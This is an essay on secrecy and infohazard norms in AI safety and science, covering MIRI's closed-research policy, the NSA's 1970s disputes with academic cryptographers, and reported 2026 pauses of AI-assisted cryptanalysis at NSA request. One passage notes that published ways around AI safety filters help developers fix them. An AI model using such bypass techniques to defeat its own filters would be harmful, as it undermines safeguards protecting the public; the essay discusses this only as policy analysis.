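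Soares, who had been Taylor's manager, replied beneath *Occupational Infohazards* that her account was much too top-down. He recalled that several researchers wanted to do closed work, which led to long discussions about whether project leaders could keep their results, directions and even participant lists private. He said he told people to come to him if they were having trouble mainly to end the discussion and get everyone back to research. He also said that only the default had changed, and that Taylor had remained welcome to publicise her own work with his full support.

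Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting as an instruction from above. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might then have changed it. In both accounts, researchers did not have to reveal whether they were on a closed project, but the accounts differ on whether colleagues could ask.

Taylor also doubted that the rule protected anything. It concealed only who had a secret project, and a rival could learn more about AI from ordinary papers than from working out which researchers had gone quiet. MIRI could have let people say that they were working on something secret without saying what. This is a fair objection, although another commenter suggested a more innocent reason for excessive silence. Some researchers may find it easier to say nothing than to remember exactly what they are allowed to say.

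Other replies disputed her comparisons. A friend had told Taylor that stopping members from talking to one another was a standard tactic of abusive cults. One commenter objected that cults do this to stop members from sharing evidence of mistreatment, whereas MIRI's rule, even as Taylor described it, covered research topics and left employees free to discuss how MIRI treated them. Another participant thought secrecy had been far more severe at Leverage Research, which Taylor had compared to MIRI, but that MIRI's leaders had underestimated the harm their own secrecy did.

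Much of the argument concerned personal difficulties that Taylor linked to this period. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attributed them mainly to influences outside MIRI, which Taylor disputed at length. The secrecy rules can be judged without settling what caused these difficulties.

### Thresholds that juniors cannot learn

People in effective altruism who work on biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and natural pandemics, have a related complaint. Experienced specialists disagree about which facts are too dangerous to discuss. Newcomers can't learn the limits by proposing examples, because the examples may be dangerous, and a senior colleague who explains why a fact is off limits may spread the dangerous information. Newcomers end up copying their seniors' caution without understanding it.

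Spiracular, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled in-person discussions of disease that people cut short or turned into long conversations about infohazards. Another complaint on the forum was that Open Philanthropy, a major funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, controlled almost all community-building in the field. Its staff were unusually cautious and too busy to explain their reasoning to everyone individually.

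As an example of what newcomers might want to examine, the complaint cited a favoured proposal to stockpile protective equipment for a catastrophic pandemic. Powered respirators for one per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost some $8 billion a year before storage. Whether that is worth the money depends on how likely such a pandemic is and how it would spread, which people are reluctant to discuss. Advocates who can't give officials their full reasons also look as if they are hiding something.

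A biosecurity grantmaker replying to the complaint agreed that the field was too opaque, but thought infohazards were only one cause. Organisations also kept quiet because writing things up takes time and they worried about their donors and public image. He expected those problems to be easier to fix. Proposed remedies for the infohazard problem included a written manual, a person whom newcomers could text for advice, and a private forum with vetted members. All of these would let juniors learn the threshold without anyone publishing every dangerous example.

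### From secrecy to insularity

Critics argue that secrecy closes a group when it hides the quality of research, because it changes how people judge one another. Outsiders can't assess work they can't read. Insiders see only part of it, so they judge a colleague by who vouches for them, how long they have belonged, and whether they agree about the danger. When someone doubts the group's conclusions, the others can suppose, perhaps sincerely, that the doubter hasn't seen the evidence. Secrecy alone does not close a group, since companies keep secrets from their competitors and still hire strangers.

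The first part of this argument is well supported. MIRI withheld work by policy, and Soares himself expected that donors and potential recruits would find it harder to judge. The claim that people rely on reputation instead is based on the testimony of a few people. Taylor recalled someone in the community telling her that if she expected AI to take a long time, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. She added that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing.

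The claim that doubt comes to look like ignorance is mostly an inference, though Taylor did say that Soares and others created an impression of superior knowledge and used it to dismiss people who disagreed. She said Soares told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already published and only needed assembling. Soares replied that he had said this in exasperation, to test whether she would admit how uncertain the timing was, and had never meant to imply he knew how to build such a system.

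Taylor pointed out that secret knowledge can be checkable. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians with secret methods proved their skill by winning contests, in which rivals could see their answers but not their methods. A safety group could similarly make predictions or solve problems that others set. One commenter thought it absurd to expect this of MIRI, since a group that knew how to build dangerous AI would have every reason not to advertise it. Taylor replied that such a group shouldn't then expect anyone to believe its claims. That seems right, because other people still lack the evidence even if the group has good reasons to hide it.

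Even if the argument is sound, secrecy is only one source of insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025, traced it mostly to other causes. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, rely on a small circle of funders, and often live with or date one another. Hiring a friend of a friend is also quicker than vetting a stranger. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, looked at why researchers outside universities avoided academic publication, he heard reasons unrelated to danger. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

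Transformer also reported complaints that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing methods that language-processing researchers already have. Interpretability researchers publish heavily, so people can fail to read the literature even without an infohazard norm. Secrecy probably makes the habit harder to correct, because outsiders who might recognise the old method never see the work.

### Why weapons laboratories could check their work

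Weapons laboratories were also closed and still did sound physics, but they had ways of finding mistakes that a small nonprofit lacks. Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, employed physicists, chemists, metallurgists, engineers and explosives experts, who could criticise work related to their own. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where scientific staff heard about problems outside their own assignments, instead of being forbidden to ask about them.

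Los Alamos also had to build a bomb that worked. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured plutonium made in a reactor and found that a planned design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another, would start reacting too early and fizzle. The laboratory abandoned that design in July and tested a different one in the New Mexico desert a year later. Codebreakers can check their work even faster, since a wrong solution usually produces gibberish.

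Secret weapons work also faced criticism from rivals. From 1952, a second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, competed with Los Alamos. When Livermore's first device failed in 1953, the explosion left part of the test tower standing, and cleared colleagues at both laboratories could see the result. Some outside reviewers also had permission to read state secrets.

MIRI had few comparable checks. Its staff mostly did theory, and a theory about how to make a future machine safe may be untestable for years. No rival with a reason to find fault had permission to read its files. A large AI company is closer to a state program, since it employs many kinds of specialist, builds systems that visibly work or don't, and has competitors trying to do better.

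Still, secrecy did not stop MIRI from recognising failure. In 2020 it announced that it had made limited progress in the research directions it began in 2017, and that its leaders were looking for more promising ones. Insiders had reached this judgement without outside critics. But outsiders could learn from such an announcement only that the work had disappointed MIRI, not which approaches had failed or why. Another group could spend years repeating the failed approaches, much as doctoral students do when nobody publishes failures.

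### Whether the norms have loosened

The evidence from 2025 and later is indirect, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. MIRI's own research secrecy matters less now because the organisation said in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. A MIRI employee later answered a complaint that infohazard fears had kept donors from seeing a full list of its projects and spending. The employee said that people overestimated the role of those fears, and that MIRI mainly wanted freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. This is a more ordinary reason for privacy, but donors still have to rely on trust.

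Newcomers seem to have more ways into the field. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years. A reader who disputed the article's picture of a closed field replied that most MATS participants publish at major conferences, but gave no count. The reader added that the UK's AI Security Institute had tried to attract traditional academics with a conference and a £15 million grant programme, which had money for only half the projects it wanted to fund. These examples suggest that much of the field now works in the open.

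AI companies have become more restrictive for reasons that have little to do with infohazards. Transformer reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind began tightening control around 2022 over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

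## The view that research should be published even when a state objects

The alignment researcher who turned against infohazard norms at Conjecture would still have kept secret a method for training AI a hundred times faster. Academic cryptographers in the 1970s were less willing to accept secrecy. They published research that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted kept out of print, although the agency had real secrets and some laws to protect them. If they were right to refuse a government, it is hard to see why a private group of researchers should have a stronger claim to stop others from publishing.

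### Why cryptographers want people to attack their ciphers

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. In the systems that followed, each user has two keys. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) compared this to a mailbox lock with two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for putting letters in and keeps the one for taking them out. The NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides of the dispute. The agency accepted that the two men had invented it without seeing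 any classified material.

Cryptographers usually can't prove that a cipher is secure, so they publish it, other people try to break it, and confidence grows as the attempts fail. Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle designed a system based on the knapsack problem, the puzzle of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the basic version, and Adi Shamir did so in 1982. Shamir had also helped invent RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Nobody had proved RSA secure either, as the computer scientist Susan Landau noted in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, but it survived the same kind of public attack. If the inventors had shown the two systems only to a few trusted friends, users would have had much less reason to prefer RSA to the knapsack system.

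Hellman made a second argument in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer. He granted that secrecy about ciphers had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now kept their records on computers and sent them over telephone lines, so weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) cited an estimate that American banks moved about $400 billion a day by computer.

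### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing articles on encryption might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The regulations required a licence to export weapons, and counted cryptographic equipment and technical data about it as weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

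Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman could legally publish. According to Hellman, the lawyer added that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the graduate students speak, because a long prosecution would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Merkle and fellow student Steve Pohlig first wanted to give their papers anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

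The Senate's intelligence committee investigated the letter and found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, as a member of the IEEE. Nobody has produced good evidence against that finding. The incident still frightened people, because an academic who receives such a letter can't tell whether one employee or a whole agency is behind it.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. The NSA's lawyers disagreed. The Justice Department's opinion stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980, so for almost two years researchers worried about a restriction that the department had already judged unconstitutional.

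### The secrecy orders of 1978

The state had a stronger power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head says that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications, passed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Only 43 of those orders covered applications that arrived without a classification marking, so private inventors received a small share of the orders. They had little protection, because no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

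George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978. The university's affiliated foundation had applied to patent his cipher device the previous October. If he disclosed how it worked, he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reason and no end date. Davida first learned of it by telephone, with several students in earshot. He was supposed to report who had seen his work, but his department's secretary might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked.

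Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order against Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors, who had designed a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. Both cases became national news. The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become the NSA's director in July 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, requested by a middle manager who hadn't noticed that the material was already public. Inman himself decided on the Nicolai order. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he believed that the agency should "err on the side of national security" when uncertain. He later complained that the inventors' lawyer and publicist had contacted the agency on the same day, and that the dispute had been good advertising for the product.

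Inman then required a board of senior staff to approve every request for a secrecy order. By 1980 the agency had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old. In January 1987, however, the Army obtained an order against Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, for a method of proving one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already presented the method at conferences in California, and the order required them to warn every American who had heard about it. Landau reported that the NSA apparently stepped in to help them, although the agency would not confirm this. The official reason for lifting the order was that the inventors were not US citizens.

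### What Inman could not say

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave a speech. In both he asked for a discussion with academics. Foreign governments sometimes used ciphers that the agency could break. If an American mathematician published an attack on a cipher of the same kind, those governments might realize theirs was weak and change systems. Published research could also expose weaknesses in American equipment, which stayed in service for decades. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some of it dated from just after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing machines to last until 2030.

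Inman could not give examples, since naming a broken foreign cipher would lead its users to replace it. In 1980 he told the House subcommittee that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country lost vital information because of publication. He suggested that the subcommittee ask the intelligence committee's chairman for its conclusions, though the subcommittee could not have the details. He also said that the government had already examined every idea academics had published, usually years earlier. For public-key methods this is quite plausible, since British government cryptographers had secretly invented them first.

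Outsiders could not rely on evidence they had never seen, though Inman's silence did not prove that he had none. The agency had also given them reasons for doubt. In the 1950s it reportedly reclassified a 1922 paper by the cryptologist William Friedman that had circulated around the world for 30 years. It also tried to stop the publication of *The Codebreakers*, David Kahn's history based on public documents. Hellman had once asked the agency's staff which subjects he should avoid, and they wouldn't tell him. MIRI's donors also had to take the danger of its research on trust, although Inman could at least point to a committee of elected politicians who had seen his evidence.

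Kahn told the subcommittee that policing ideas would do the country far more harm than good. Davida argued that it would not work because theory and application are too close in computer science, where a microprocessor could turn an almost abstract idea into a machine overnight. Inman agreed that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas" and thought that any scheme would need the consent of the people it regulated.

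Inman had wanted more than consent, and the NSA was interested in powers over private research like those in the Atomic Energy Act. According to the agency's internal history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control.

### The voluntary review of 1981

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with funding from the National Science Foundation. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. At the first meeting, in March 1980, the general counsel asked the others to accept provisionally that public cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. They would have to take this on faith, since none of them had a clearance or had asked for one. In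 May the group voted seven to one to consider a system of restraint before publication.

The Public Cryptography Study Group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Its 1981 plan let an author send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and might suggest changes, deletions or a delay, with as much explanation as it could give. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to take part, and those that did could ignore the outcome.

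Davida, the only member to dissent, argued in his minority report that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau saw the agreement as ending mathematicians' freedom from the kind of restraint physicists had faced since Los Alamos.

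By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the agency had handled about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, and both were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein did not describe the changes, so it is unclear how much the authors gave up. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, which suggests that a good share of its authors cooperated. The low number of objections is harder to interpret, since an author with an alarming result could choose not to submit it.

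NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip past them, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. They also disliked reviewing a paper while a journal's referees were already reading it. Expert reviewers can miss a breakthrough even with the proposal in front of them. The agency had earlier reviewed the grant application that paid for RSA and raised no objection, because Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had worded it so generally that, as the internal history put it, the agency "did not spot the threat".

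MIRI treated the same difficulty as a reason to withhold results by default, while the cryptographers concluded that no reviewer deserved that much deference. Either response will sometimes be wrong, and which is better depends on whether needlessly withholding a result or wrongly publishing one does more harm.

The scheme was voluntary, but the state could put pressure on researchers who refused. Inman had warned that he might ask Congress for a law if the talks failed. The government also paid for much of the research. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his proposal, and he learned that the NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify his work. The foundation gave him the grant in December, on condition that he let it review potentially classifiable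 results for up to sixty days before publication. MIT objected to these terms. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, but only at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

This voluntary system is the closest historical parallel to a government-backed infohazard norm, and it did not last. Pierce judged as early as 1984 that it had failed, and proposed limited review established by law. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the system for about a decade, until it "fell apart" because cryptography had found so many new uses. Wallerstein had also warned that it would be hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency that understood their papers because it used cryptography itself.

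### Export rules and the Bernstein case

Congress never created the compulsory review that Davida feared, but the export rules remained. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described officials using those rules to restrict academic research even at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department classed his submission as munitions. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then said it had meant to restrict only the code, which left him free to publish the paper.

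Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and later that year that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The government moved most civilian encryption from the arms regulations to the Commerce Department's export rules, and she ruled against those too. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Bernstein therefore won the freedom to publish, but the case produced no binding appeals court ruling.

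In the mid-1990s the NSA also began to shift from delaying the spread of cryptography to helping private companies secure their communications, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

Bernstein's argument would not help an employee of a private safety group, because the First Amendment limits the government and does not give anyone the right to publish an employer's research.

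### The weapon of openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quoted on secrets and status, defended publication more broadly. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) takes its title from Niels Bohr, who thought openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed to make public decisions. He accepted that openness also strengthens adversaries, so by "weapon" he meant the advantage that remains after subtracting their gains.

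He believed that openness is an advantage in the long run. A secret project can move fast for a few years, especially in a war, but people who escape outside criticism make worse decisions, and the project's results decline. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes his conclusion that open societies will tend to develop better technology than secretive rivals. Policymakers should therefore lean strongly towards openness, even when secrecy is tempting in the short term.

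A respondent to the post accepted that secrecy makes organisations less accurate and more prone to corruption, but questioned whether the damage keeps growing. If it does, every secret programme eventually does more harm than good. If the damage stays about the same each year, secrecy can remain worthwhile indefinitely. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and they did not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The respondent admitted that this comparison is crude, because growing budgets could have hidden the decay. But Kantrowitz's argument needs evidence that the damage grows steadily, and he supplied little, as the post's own discussion noted.

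The respondent preferred selective disclosure, which means sharing information in whatever way most favours careful actors over dangerous ones. Often this means publishing to everyone, such as when the dangerous actors already know the information or can't use it. Sometimes it means telling only a few people. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program, for example, commonly warn the vendor first so that it can fix the flaw before criminals hear about it. The case for caution is stronger when the defenders are far more skilled than their enemies, so a police force that is better than terrorists at imagining attacks would be foolish to publish its ideas.

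Selective disclosure needs someone to decide who is careful, and the cryptographers disputed the NSA's right to do that. It also needs the recipients to keep quiet. But it addresses a weakness in Kantrowitz's argument, which is mainly about nations competing over many years, because a society that gains from openness on average can still be badly harmed by one publication.

### What a capabilities idea gains from publication

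Publishing attacks improves ciphers because people can replace a broken one. When Shamir broke the knapsack system, nobody had to keep using it. Replacement can be slow and incomplete because old machines stay in service, and an eavesdropper can still read messages recorded before the change. But users end up better protected than if the flaw had stayed hidden.

Public testing does much less for an AI capabilities idea than for a cipher. Suppose someone publishes a cheaper way to train AI systems and other researchers test it. If it fails, they drop it, and its inventor can stop worrying about a secret that was never dangerous. If it works, every developer has it, including the careless ones, and no safer version can replace it. Publishing may still be right, because large companies may already use the method privately, or because the cheaper systems may do more good than harm, as Hellman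 believed of strong commercial ciphers. But that last argument depends on the benefits of AI, and the value of attacking ciphers in public does not support it.

The parallel with cryptography is better for ideas meant to make AI safe. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, like a cipher, has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it. Outsiders who publish a way around the filter show the developer what to fix, and the developer can fix it quickly if the model runs on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can make them install the fix. Tests on today's systems may also fail to show whether a safety method would work on a much more capable one. Even so, other people have little reason to rely on a safety method that its inventors keep private, just as they have little reason to rely on an untested cipher.

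Interpretability research falls on both sides of this line, so somebody has to judge each result, and the person who made the discovery usually wants credit for it. Hellman later admitted that this desire had affected him. At the height of the dispute he told himself to forget about what was right, because he had "a tiger by the tail" and would never have more influence on society. Years later he recognised his own reasoning in a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He still thought he would have done most of what he did, but said that "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

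## The view that dangerous AI findings belong under state control

Hellman decided for himself whether to publish, and years later he admitted that ambition had influenced him. Supporters of state control think no discoverer should have that choice. They argue that releasing an idea dangerous enough to hide could harm people who had no say in its release. A government that answers to those people should decide instead, and it should be able to enforce its decision on researchers who disagree.

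Private norms can't bind people who disagree with them. Frédéric Joliot was free to refuse Leo Szilard's request to keep fission research secret, and an AI researcher who sees no danger in a result is free to post it. A government may also know things that researchers don't. As director of the NSA, Bobby Inman knew which foreign ciphers his agency could read, while the cryptographer Martin Hellman could not find out which subjects to avoid. Hiding a result may also protect a company's lead over its rivals, so a company deciding whether to publish has to judge its own motives.

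In autumn 2026 the US government came close to acting on this view. After AI companies told the government about weaknesses they had found in the mathematics behind encryption, the NSA reportedly asked them to stop looking.

### What companies and officials said publicly

Public-key cryptography, which grew out of Diffie and Hellman's work, protects much of the internet. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that AI might break the unproven mathematical assumptions behind this cryptography. Governments already planned to replace the older systems because a powerful quantum computer could defeat them. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics.

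Two sets of results became public in the same week and are easy to confuse. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found with AI, on some of the lattice-based mathematics that several post-quantum systems use. The MIT cryptographer Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) judged that the attack would need quantum computers of astronomical power to threaten any system in use. The findings that worried the government were separate, and the companies have not published them.

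On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. The agency said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Eight large technology companies supported the call. On the same day the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply over the following days.

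Anthropic and OpenAI explained themselves in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed before the researchers found them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

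The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Even if every anonymous claim about the NSA turned out to be wrong, two rival firms had publicly agreed to keep true mathematical results secret because they thought them dangerous, and had let a government advise them on the timing.

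Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA, said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on a podcast released on 6 December, saying that the government would "set the plan and the rules of engagement" (Ammon News, *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*). He thought it was right for the government to decide how companies released such findings and who saw them first.

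Altman is the most prominent supporter of state control in this case, but his support was narrow. He called encryption special because the government has such a strong interest in it, and he did not say that officials should decide what happens to every powerful AI idea. He also runs one of the firms that the rules would cover, and may have reasons to stay on good terms with the people who write them.

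### What rests on unnamed sources

The joint statement mentions neither a pause nor a request from the NSA. Both come from journalists' unnamed sources.

Several outlets reported parts of the story within a week, and *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists their reports in order. The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that could break encryption. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this work. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. If so, the NSA may not have wanted a lasting pause, since some of the research would continue under its oversight.

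On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Private talks had begun in the summer, and the matter was kept secret for months.

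Reuters gave the most detailed account of the NSA's plans on the same day, which Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November. One of the two said Anthropic had been holding off since October.

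The two sources described three rules that the agency was weighing:

- People in the AI industry would need US government clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would have to limit how far their commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the agency meant them as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement and declined further comment.

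The pause probably happened in some form, because several newsrooms reported it and no company denied it, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Altman's remarks also fit the reports. The proposed rules are less certain because they come from two people describing a plan that the agency could still change. VandeHei's broadest claim has the least support. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, but he named no source, company or model.

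### How a request could become something like classification

A warhead design includes dimensions, materials and measurements that somebody had to obtain in a laboratory. A person or machine with no access to a secret weakness in a cipher can find it by reasoning alone, so classifying it would mean restricting a mathematical fact. Some physical barrier remains, because the companies reportedly thought turning their progress into a working attack would take a great deal of computing power. That barrier gets lower as computers get cheaper.

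In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked companies to stop doing the research. It began by asking, as Szilard and Breit had done, though a request from an intelligence agency carries more weight than one from a colleague. The agency also asked for more than it got under the voluntary review of 1981, when it read finished papers and authors could ignore its advice.

In 2026 the agency could halt much of the work with a handful of private conversations, because the most worrying results came from unreleased models at a few companies. Breit had benefited from a similar bottleneck in 1940 at the office of the *Physical Review*. Inman lacked this advantage in the 1970s, when he had to persuade scattered academics who wanted to publish and whose universities would defend them.

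Each proposed rule addresses a risk that would remain if the government only asked companies to cooperate. Clearances would let the government choose who does the work instead of leaving that to each company. Giving the government a first look at findings would stop a company from deciding alone that one was harmless. Limits on commercial users are necessary because clearing a firm's employees achieves little if customers can ask its model about the same findings.

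Together, the rules would resemble classification, because researchers would need official permission to work on the subject and officials would control who sees the results. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Private employees often need clearances for sensitive government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

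### Whether nuclear secrecy law already covers AI models

Congress has already put nuclear weapons information under state control. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this information is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person works it out alone. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this law may already apply to AI models.

Zhang and Henderson start from a 1979 lawsuit. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material, and the government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop it from printing his article. The government's lawyers conceded that the science was in the public domain, but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. Zhang and Henderson infer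 that a chatbot that assembles a bomb design from public sources may be doing what Morland did, so its answer could be an illegal disclosure.

The consequences depend on how a company releases its model. A closed model runs on the company's own computers, where the company can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. If users could extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights might count as secret from the moment they encoded the information. Releasing them would then be the offence, and nobody could undo the release.

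The Act punishes people who disclose such information intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that it will be used to do so. A developer might say that it had no such reason, but the judge in 1979 seemed to take the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm. Zhang and Henderson add that developers have publicly warned about these risks. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and such a statement would make it harder to plead ignorance.

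If the argument is right, the energy secretary could already subpoena a developer to examine a model's answers, and the attorney general could ask a court to block a release. A federal law this broad might also override state laws on the same danger, such as parts of the AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024.

The argument relies heavily on one preliminary ruling about a magazine, and Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the ruling is not binding. The harder cases also differ from Morland's, because a future AI system might contain no bomb design but be able to work one out when asked. Zhang and Henderson leave open at what point its reasoning would become secret.

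They want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They write that private conversations might work for a few big companies, but that smaller developers will reach the same thresholds and need a known procedure. Their advice also applies to the encryption episode, in which the NSA seems to have dealt with companies through individual conversations.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right tool. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. They suggest that if ordinary people can soon get the same help from an AI model, governments may do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon than on restricting information.

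The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters, and NSA director Bobby Inman never won similar powers over cryptography. Putting AI findings in general under state control would require a new law. Without one, officials would have to keep relying on requests.

### Whether a state can keep mathematics to itself

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

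Comparing those two figures makes the pause look more damaging than it probably was. The 90 days refer to the models' general ability, and a company can stop one line of research while its models keep improving. Better models might help recover some of the lost time when the work resumed. The objection is still serious, because a rival could find a particular weakness first without having a general lead.

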